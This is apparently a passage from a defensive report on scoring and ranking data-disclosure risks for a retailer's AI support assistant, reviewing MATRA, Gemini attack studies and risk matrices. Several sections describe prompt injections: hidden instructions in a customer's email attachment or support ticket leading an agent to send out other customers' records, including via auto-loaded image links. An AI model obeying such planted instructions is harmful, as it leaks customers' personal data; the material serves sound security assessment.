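This formula reproduces the study's scores for four of its eight prompt injections. The other four scores are lower than the formula gives, in one case 2.6 instead of 3.2, so anyone using the scores should recalculate them from the factors.

### A malicious customer in MATRA

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) assesses a scenario close to the retailer's. A developer runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, to answer customer-support emails. The agent can run commands on the developer's computer, query the live customer database and send messages. A malicious customer sends an email with instructions hidden in an attachment, hoping that the agent will look up other customers' records and send them out.

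In MATRA, the assessor first names an asset and an outcome, here the theft of customers' personal data, and rates the impact as low, moderate or high. She then draws an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the outcome into the objectives an attacker must achieve and the possible routes to each. In this scenario, the attacker has to achieve two objectives, manipulating the model and getting the data out.

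For every route, the assessor compares the attacker's capability with the skill required, then estimates how likely the route is to succeed against the existing controls. The attacker will choose the easiest route to each objective but must achieve all the objectives, so the overall likelihood is

L = min over objectives (max over routes to that objective)

This rule is a sensible way to treat prompt injection. The theft in this scenario requires two objectives, and manipulating the model is only one of them, so the system's owner can prevent the theft by blocking the other.

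Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact as high because of the regulatory consequences, and calculate the risk under different controls:

| Controls | Manipulating the model | Getting the data out | Overall likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High | High | High | 9 |
| Commands run in a sandbox with no network access | High | High | High | 9 |
| Email restricted to approved recipients, and links carrying data removed from replies | High | Low | Low | 3 |

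The sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, did not change the score. It stopped the agent from sending data out through a command, but the email tool and the chat application ran outside it, and the chat application would automatically load an image whose address contained stolen data. The two further controls, which appear to be added on top of the sandbox, closed those channels. Manipulation of the model remained highly likely throughout, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

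The fall from 9 to 3 may be optimistic for a support assistant. The attacker is a customer who has written in, so a list of approved recipients that includes customers would include her. The list would stop the theft only if it excluded customers, and then the agent could not answer them. The retailer could instead have an employee read each reply before it goes out, or limit replies to fixed templates.

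One judgement can also change the final score. MATRA's tables give a low likelihood when the attacker has low capability, the route requires moderate skill, and controls make success unlikely. If the assessor decides the same route requires only low skill, the likelihood rises to moderate and the final risk from 3 to 6. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about how much skill it takes to hide data in an email.

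The impact scale is a bigger problem for bulk extraction because it has only three levels, none of which is defined by the number of records disclosed. Van hamme and colleagues rated eight of the nine scenarios they identified for this agent as high impact. If the retailer introduced a quota that reduced the possible disclosure from 100,000 customers' data to 60 customers' data a day, the impact might still be rated high, in which case the score would remain 9. A retailer that judged controls by their effect on the score would then conclude that the quota was worthless.

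The assessment also leaves out accidental leaks of PII from the database. It rates the impact of a deliberate breach of confidentiality but marks an accidental one as not applicable. Yet an agent that answers customers' emails could include one person's booking in a reply to someone else without any attack. Van hamme and colleagues do assess other accidents, including one in which the model omits a condition when cancelling unpaid bookings and cancels paid ones as well. That risk scores 6, and giving the agent a read-only database login reduces it to 3. The same login would not have stopped the malicious customer, who only needed to read data. The researchers acknowledge that MATRA does not include privacy-specific threat modelling, and they recommend combining it with a method that does.

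### Fourteen threats to users of Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, scored threats to people who use Google's Gemini assistants. The attacker sends an email, calendar invitation or shared document containing planted instructions, which take effect when the victim asks the assistant about messages, meetings or files. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts and rated each with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars.

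Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. The factors are the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time needed, how often an opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do. For example, an attack might need only a laptop (3), a proficient attacker (2), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day's preparation (3), work at any time (3), and start when the victim makes an everyday request (2). Its average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 required for "very likely".

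They score impact differently, using the highest of four ratings for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. A matrix then combines likelihood and impact.

| Risk | Threats |
|---|---|
| Critical | Stealing emails; secretly streaming video of the user; opening the windows at home; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings; phishing |
| High | Offensive content; switching on the boiler; switching on the lights; locating the user |
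| Medium | Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, slightly more than the ten out of 14 (71%) in their own list. More importantly, they rate 13 of the 14 threats "very likely" and the other, phishing, "likely", so the ranking depends almost entirely on impact.

Using the highest impact rating suits privacy harms better than using an average, which can hide a serious harm in one category. Stealing emails has a critical impact on privacy but a negligible one on money, operations and safety. Numbering the five impact levels from 0 to 4 and averaging the attack's four ratings would have given it a 1, or "minor", and lowered its overall risk in the matrix from critical to medium. The retailer should use the highest rating for the same reason.

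The average works less well for likelihood, because some of the factors are essential to an attack. An attack that requires access to the assistant's private source code scores 0 for knowledge. If it scores 3 on every other factor, its average is still 2.5, so it counts as very likely even though hardly anyone could attempt it. MATRA avoids this by using the lowest likelihood among the necessary objectives.

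These ratings also describe the harm to one user, so "critical" can mean that an attacker reads one person's emails. For the retailer, it would more naturally mean losing a large part of the customer table. Nassi and colleagues wanted to convince the industry that it was underestimating such attacks, and they tested early-2025 versions of Gemini. Google has since added confirmation steps, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions. The researchers estimate that suitable mitigations would reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

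### How well scores separate attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether established scoring systems can tell attacks on language models apart. They scored 56 published attacks, eight of each of seven types, using DREAD, OWASP's Risk Rating, CVSS (the industry's ten-point severity scale) and SSVC (which recommends how urgently to act). They found that the results varied little between attacks and concluded that many of the systems' factors were unsuitable for attacks on language models.

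The DREAD scores for three of the types illustrate the problem. A jailbreak makes a model break its safety rules, and a black-box jailbreak does so without access to the model's inner workings. An evasion attack slightly changes a text so that a model misreads it.

| Type of attack | Average DREAD score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box jailbreak | 7.2 | 6.6–7.8 |
| Prompt injection | 7.1 | 6.2–8.0 |
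| Evasion | 7.0 | 6.2–7.6 |

The CVSS ratings for the evasion attacks show no effect on confidentiality. An organisation worried about its customer table would therefore see almost the same DREAD score for an attack that cannot disclose records as for one that can. Discoverability does very little to distinguish the attacks, since 17 of these 24 received a 5 for it.

CVSS has a different weakness here. All eight prompt injections received a high rating for damage to integrity, but none received more than a low rating for loss of confidentiality. That may be reasonable for a chatbot with nothing to disclose, but when the same model is connected to a customer database through a powerful service account, confidentiality becomes the main concern. Indirect prompt injection scored 5.9 in the study, while ForcedLeak, an indirect injection in a product that stores customer records, scored 9.4 under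 a different version of CVSS. The two versions are not exactly comparable, but a gap this large probably reflects the system behind the model more than the technique.

The scoring systems can also lead to different responses. One attack in the study targets language models that judge answers. DREAD, CVSS and OWASP's Risk Rating all rate it medium, but SSVC recommends immediate action. SSVC gives the same recommendation for seven of the eight prompt injections, so it would not help a small security team decide where to begin.

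This evidence has its own serious weakness, because language models did the scoring. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI each rated every factor, and the researchers averaged and rounded the ratings and reviewed the reasoning. GPT-4o gave two different attacks identical scores until the researchers asked it to distinguish between them. Then it changed three factors by one point each. Llama gave three other attacks identical scores. Perplexity AI rated the same attacks' effect on confidentiality differently under two of the systems.

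Averaging and rounding three sets of ratings also brings the scores closer together. Some of the lack of variation may therefore come from the raters and the procedure, not the scoring systems. The scores may also be similar partly because the attacks are similarly severe, since researchers tend to publish attacks that work well.

The researchers checked their procedure on nine ordinary software flaws with published ratings. It matched the published ratings on all the CVSS factors for seven flaws, but on all the SSVC factors for only one. The flaws dated from 2014 to 2019, so the models might have memorized some of the ratings. A panel of human experts scoring the same 56 attacks would be a better test, although the experts would also disagree. The study is a good reason not to rely on small differences in score, but it does not prove that scoring is useless.

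### Why a rough order can still help

Security teams need a way to decide which risks to address first, and a rough ranking that everyone can see is often better than a private one. Van hamme and colleagues accept that their likelihoods depend on expert judgement. They use coarse scales to avoid false precision, and they record a rating at every step so that others can challenge it. Someone who disagrees about the skill needed for one route can change that rating and see whether the result changes.

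Scores are also more reliable for comparing one system before and after a change than for comparing different systems. The most useful result in the MATRA case study is that the sandbox left two channels open. An assessor can verify this by listing the channels, and it remains true however she scores the original risk.

A shared order works best when the risks near the top call for the same controls. OWASP puts prompt injection first, but it recommends assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and designing the system to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. Those limits also reduce the risks of disclosure and excessive agency. Restricting each customer to her own rows helps with all of the top three risks in the 2026 list, so the retailer does not have to decide which should rank first.

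The ranking is harmful when it leads an organization to spend money on the wrong control. A retailer might read that prompt injection is the greatest risk and buy a filter for it, but keep a lookup tool that an ordinary question can exploit, like the one in Tenable's travel assistant. OWASP's list is a good source of questions about a system, such as whether untrusted text can reach the model or whether its login has too much access. The answers should determine which controls come first.

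Scoring whole scenarios, as MATRA does, also prevents a risk register from counting one theft several times. However, MATRA's rule of taking only the easiest route can understate a risk with several moderate routes. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend looking at all the workable routes as well as the easiest one.

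### Data exposed and data taken

Incident records could eventually replace some of this judgement, but they often mix exposures, where someone could have obtained data, with cases where there is evidence that someone did. Vulnerability databases, from which OWASP drew many of its incidents, mainly record flaws, and a researcher may report a flaw before any criminal has used it. ForcedLeak and the demonstrations on Supabase and ServiceNow were all exposures.

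Assessors who treat every exposure as a theft will overestimate how often attackers succeed. Counting only proven thefts probably gives too low a figure, because companies may not notice a theft or may keep it quiet. Exposures are useful for identifying the faults developers keep making, while thefts give some idea of what attackers actually try.

Incident counts also give little information about the size of each incident. An assistant giving one employee the chief executive's home address counts the same as an assistant disclosing 100,000 customers' records. Disclosure could rank second because of many small leaks, a few enormous ones, or both, and the retailer would need different controls in each case. To help assess bulk extraction, an incident database would have to record how many people were exposed, how many had their data taken, and how the data leaked.

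The retailer can collect these figures itself. Suppose a customer reports that the assistant gave her a stranger's order, and the developers find that the lookup tool has never checked who owns an order. The exposure is all 100,000 customers. If the logs show which customers appeared in each answer, the retailer might establish that 40 people's orders went to someone else, 38 of them to a single account that tried consecutive numbers. If the logs record only that the service account ran queries, the retailer cannot rule out the loss of the whole table and may have to notify everyone in it.

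## A worked ranking for one assistant

Once the retailer knows how many people each fault could expose, it can rank its risks by expected loss, the average harm per year. For one threat scenario,

expected loss = events per year × records per event × severity weight

An ordinary customer record has a severity weight of 1, so the result is measured in ordinary records per year. The retailer and all the inputs below are invented.

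| Scenario | Events per year | Records per event | Weight | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration: a customer asks for one customer number after another and copies the whole table | 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Injected ticket: an outsider's support ticket makes the staff assistant email out other customers' records | 0.2 | 2,000 | 1 | 400 |
| Inference: an employee who may see only sales totals works out which people she knows bought glucose meters | 2 | 5 | 20 | 200 |
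| Accident: the assistant shows one customer's order to someone else | 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 |

The estimate of 2,000 records for the injected ticket assumes that ten staff questions bring up the ticket before anyone notices, and that the assistant can read 200 customers' records per question. The weight of 20 is a value judgement that revealing one person's probable diabetes is as bad as disclosing 20 ordinary records.

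Enumeration makes up 94% of the total of 10,650. Ranking by the retailer's complaint log would put accidents above enumeration, because the log would show an accident nearly every week and probably no enumeration.

### The same risks on a five-by-five matrix

Many organisations would score these scenarios on a risk matrix instead. Suppose the retailer uses five levels for frequency and five for impact, each covering a tenfold range.

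| Level | Events per year | Weighted records per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01 | Under 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | 10 to under 100 |
| 3 | 0.1 to under 1 | 100 to under 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 to under 10 | 1,000 to under 10,000 |
| 5 | 10 or more | 10,000 or more |

Multiplying the two levels gives these scores:

| Scenario | Frequency level | Impact level | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
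| Enumeration | 3 | 5 | 15 | 10,000 |
| Injected ticket | 3 | 4 | 12 | 400 |
| Inference | 4 | 3 | 12 | 200 |
| Accident | 5 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

Enumeration has 25 times the expected loss of the injected ticket, but its matrix score is only 1.25 times as high. A manager who saw only the scores might reasonably split the budget almost equally between the two risks.

This is called range compression. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses it as one of 24 problems with such methods. Because the levels are ranks, not amounts, multiplying them has no defined meaning.

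Small changes in judgement can also reverse the order. If the assessor puts the frequency of enumeration at 0.09 instead of 0.1, the frequency drops to level 2 and enumeration's score falls to 10, below both the injected ticket and inference, although its expected loss is still 9,000. Krisper reports that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and an assessor who rated the impact of enumeration at 4 instead of 5 would give it a score of 12, the same as the two scenarios below it.

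Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The retailer's four scenarios have this pattern, since their order by frequency is the exact reverse of their order by impact. Data breaches in general may well have it too, because small mistakes are common and the loss of a whole table is rare.

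Krisper cites an example from Cox and colleagues that compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The standard's risk matrix rates the weekly leak as the higher risk, although the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

If the retailer has to use a matrix, it would do better to add the levels than to multiply them. Each level here covers a tenfold range, so adding levels roughly corresponds to multiplying the underlying amounts, and each point in the total represents roughly a factor of ten. Enumeration would score 8, the injected ticket and inference 7, and accidents 6. Rating enumeration at 0.09 would then leave it tied for first instead of dropping it to third. But the retailer has to estimate the frequencies and record counts to choose the levels, so it may as well multiply those estimates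 directly.

### Limiting customers to their own records

Suppose the retailer makes the database return only the signed-in customer's own rows. Enumeration is still possible if this check fails, perhaps because a developer forgot to protect a copy of the table. If the check fails for one attempt in 100, successful enumerations fall from 0.1 to 0.001 a year. The check also prevents 40 of the 50 yearly accidents. The other ten happen on the staff side.

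| Scenario | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injected ticket | 400 | 400 |
| Inference | 200 | 200 |
| Enumeration | 10,000 | 100 |
| Accident | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 10,650 | 710 |

The injected ticket now leads. Nothing about it has changed, because support staff may still look up any customer.

The order in which the retailer adds controls therefore affects how useful each one appears. A filter that stopped half of all injected tickets would prevent the loss of 200 records a year, which is 2% of the total loss before the ownership check is added and 28% after.

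The retailer could next limit each support agent to customers with open tickets. If ten agents, each with 40 open tickets, ask the questions that bring up the planted ticket, the attacker can get at most 400 people's records, and the expected loss falls from 400 to 80. Inference then ranks first, with an expected loss of 200. The employee in the inference scenario uses only sales totals, so neither rule affects her.

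### How firm the order is

The inputs are guesses, so the retailer needs to know how wrong they would have to be to change its decision. Suppose each frequency could be off by a factor of five in either direction and the weight for inference could be anywhere from 5 to 80, while the records per event stay the same.

| Scenario | Expected loss before the ownership check | Expected loss after it |
|---|---|---|
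| Enumeration | 2,000–50,000 | 20–500 |
| Injected ticket | 80–2,000 | 80–2,000 |
| Inference | 10–4,000 | 10–4,000 |
| Accident | 10–250 | 2–50 |

Before the check, enumeration has a very secure lead. With the other estimates unchanged, its risk would drop to that of the injected ticket only if someone copied the table less than once in 250 years. The severity weight doesn't affect this comparison, because both attackers take the same kind of record.

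After the check, it is much less certain that the injected ticket ranks above inference. The two would tie if the retailer doubled inference's weight to 40, if inference happened four times a year instead of two, or if a ticket attack succeeded once in ten years instead of once in five. All three changes are plausible.

Krisper recommends giving ranges for the inputs and using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each input and recalculates the result. Suppose the inputs vary independently and every value in a range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, so that halving an estimate is as likely as doubling it. Before the ownership check, enumeration would rank first in about 99.8% of draws. After the check, inference would rank above the injected ticket in about a third of draws.

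The retailer can therefore add the ownership check without better estimates, but it needs them to choose between limiting staff access and protecting its sales totals. Searching last year's query logs for pairs of totals that differ by one person would be an easy way to start, although many such pairs would come from employees who weren't trying to find out what anyone bought.

### Rare, large losses

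The expected loss of 10,000 records a year is an average that no single year will match. In about nine years out of ten, nobody enumerates the table and the retailer loses nothing, but in the tenth it loses all 100,000 records. Ten thousand separate one-record accidents a year would have the same average, but the retailer could respond to each one and correct the cause long before it had affected everyone.

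The average is even more misleading after the ownership check. Enumeration now ranks third, with an expected loss of 100, but an attacker who succeeds at it still takes 50 times as many records as one who uses the injected ticket.

Krisper also recommends a loss exceedance curve, which shows how likely a loss is to reach or exceed each size. The table gives a simple version for single events, assuming they occur independently at the estimated rates.

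| Weighted loss from one event | Yearly chance before the ownership check | Yearly chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 90% | 89% |
| 2,000 or more | 26% | 18% |
| 100,000 or more | 9.5% | 0.1% |

The retailer can define its worst credible case as the largest loss with at least a 1% chance of happening in a year. The ownership check reduces that case from 100,000 to 2,000. A hospital might choose a stricter cutoff of 0.01%, and its worst credible case would stay at 100,000 after the same check.

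The 0.1% depends on the assumption that the check fails for one attempt in 100, which is hard to verify. The number of records reachable if it fails is much easier to establish, because an assessor can count them. She should report that number next to the estimate, so that a manager who doubts the 0.1% can still see how many records a failure could expose.

### Harm that does not grow with the count

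Losing twice as many records does not always do twice as much harm. Suppose one accidental disclosure in 1,000 gives a home address to someone the customer is hiding from. The retailer might give such a disclosure a weight of 10,000. At 50 accidents a year, it would happen about once every 20 years, so its expected loss would be

0.05 × 1 × 10,000 = 500

That would rank second before the ownership check, above the injected ticket, but in the first table it is grouped in one row with minor accidents. Harms this different need separate scenarios, and a deliberate search for one person's address also needs its own.

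The retailer's own costs grow more slowly than the number of records. Investigating a large breach might cost 50,000 euros however many people it affects, plus two euros per person for letters and calls. Enumeration would then cost 250,000 euros, or an average of 25,000 a year. The injected ticket would cost 54,000 euros, or an average of 10,800 a year. Measured this way, enumeration is 2.3 times as serious as the injected ticket, instead of 25 times.

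Both measures are useful, for different purposes. A finance director needs the cost in euros to set a budget, but that cost would be a poor measure of harm to customers, who suffer the loss of their data whether or not the retailer has already paid for the investigation.

### Breach-notification duties

Breach-reporting laws add their own costs, which can rise sharply once a breach crosses a threshold. In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 33 requires an organisation to notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The notice must give the approximate numbers of people and records affected where possible, and the organisation can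 supply missing details later. The organisation must document every breach, including those it does not report.

If the breach is likely to create a high risk, the organisation also has to inform the people affected, as Thomas Helbing explains in his legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover. Helbing adds that an authority can penalise inadequate security separately, so a retailer that leaks data and fails to notify may be fined for both.

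These thresholds depend on the risk to people and set no minimum number of records. Revealing that five people probably have diabetes could therefore require the retailer to inform them, while revealing 2,000 customers' delivery dates might not. The 72-hour deadline also makes good logs more useful.

The EU may soon relax these rules. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU agreed to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only when a high risk is likely. The European Commission's original proposal also included a longer deadline and a focus on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Neither change is law yet. In late November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations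 were still waiting for the Parliament to adopt its position. If the changes pass, the retailer would no longer have to report many of its small accidents to the authority, but they would harm customers just as much.

US health law gives more weight to the number of people. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies mainly to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. A shop that only sells glucose meters would usually not be covered, but one that also runs a pharmacy might be.

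An organisation covered by HIPAA must notify everyone affected by a breach of unsecured health information. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the organisation must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) within 60 days of discovery (HHS, *Breach Notification Rule*). It can report smaller breaches to HHS annually (D3Rx, *HIPAA HHS and Media Breach Notification (45 CFR 164.406-408)*).

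Publicity is a further harm to the organisation. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the organisation must notify prominent media there, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*. HHS also publishes a list of organisations with breaches affecting more than 500 people, as described in Federal Register's *breach notification for unsecured protected health information* (2009). Even a small breach can become public, because if the organisation has outdated contact details for ten or more affected people, HHS requires it to post a notice on its home page for at least 90 days or give notice through major media.

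If these rules applied to the retailer, a quota of 60 customers a day would let a thief with one staff account take the data of more than 500 people by the ninth day. Catching the thief by the eighth day would avoid the early report and the public listing. But the harm to 480 customers is almost as great as the harm to 540, so the retailer should record legal duties in a separate column rather than change the severity weights.

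### Repeating the ranking

The same method works for other assistants, with six steps.

1. **Name the scenarios.** The assessor lists what could happen to each asset. Van hamme and colleagues keep only attackers with a believable motive and a way in, and they include accidents. Each possible incident should fit only one scenario.

2. **Bound the records.** The assessor traces what the login can reach, how much the model can read and how much can leave through each channel. She should assume that nobody notices the attack unless an automatic limit stops it.

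3. **Estimate the frequency as a range.** A clean record proves less than it seems to. If the retailer has seen no enumeration in two years, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 a year at the usual 95% confidence level, even if its logs would have revealed every case. The retailer's estimate of 0.1 therefore has to rest partly on judgement and on other companies' experience.

4. **Score every scenario.** The assessor records the expected loss, the worst credible case and any legal duties. MATRA, the method by Van hamme and colleagues, can use fully quantitative estimates in place of its three levels, so an organisation that already follows it does not have to start again.

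5. **Apply one control.** The assessor changes only the inputs that the control affects. Krisper criticises a common engineering method for lowering a risk score when a fault is easy to detect, since detection alone does not make the hazard smaller. An alarm reduces the loss only if someone acts on it. If the retailer's staff take an hour to respond, an attacker who receives 50 records every ten seconds will already have 18,000.

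6. **Score every scenario again.** The ownership check reduced accidents as well as enumeration, so rescoring only the scenario it was meant for would have missed part of its benefit. The assessor can then compare the reduction with the cost. In the example, the ownership check prevents an expected loss of 9,940 records a year, and limiting staff to open tickets prevents another 320. The second rule could still be worthwhile, but the retailer should compare it with the cost of protecting its sales totals, which might prevent a loss of up to 200.
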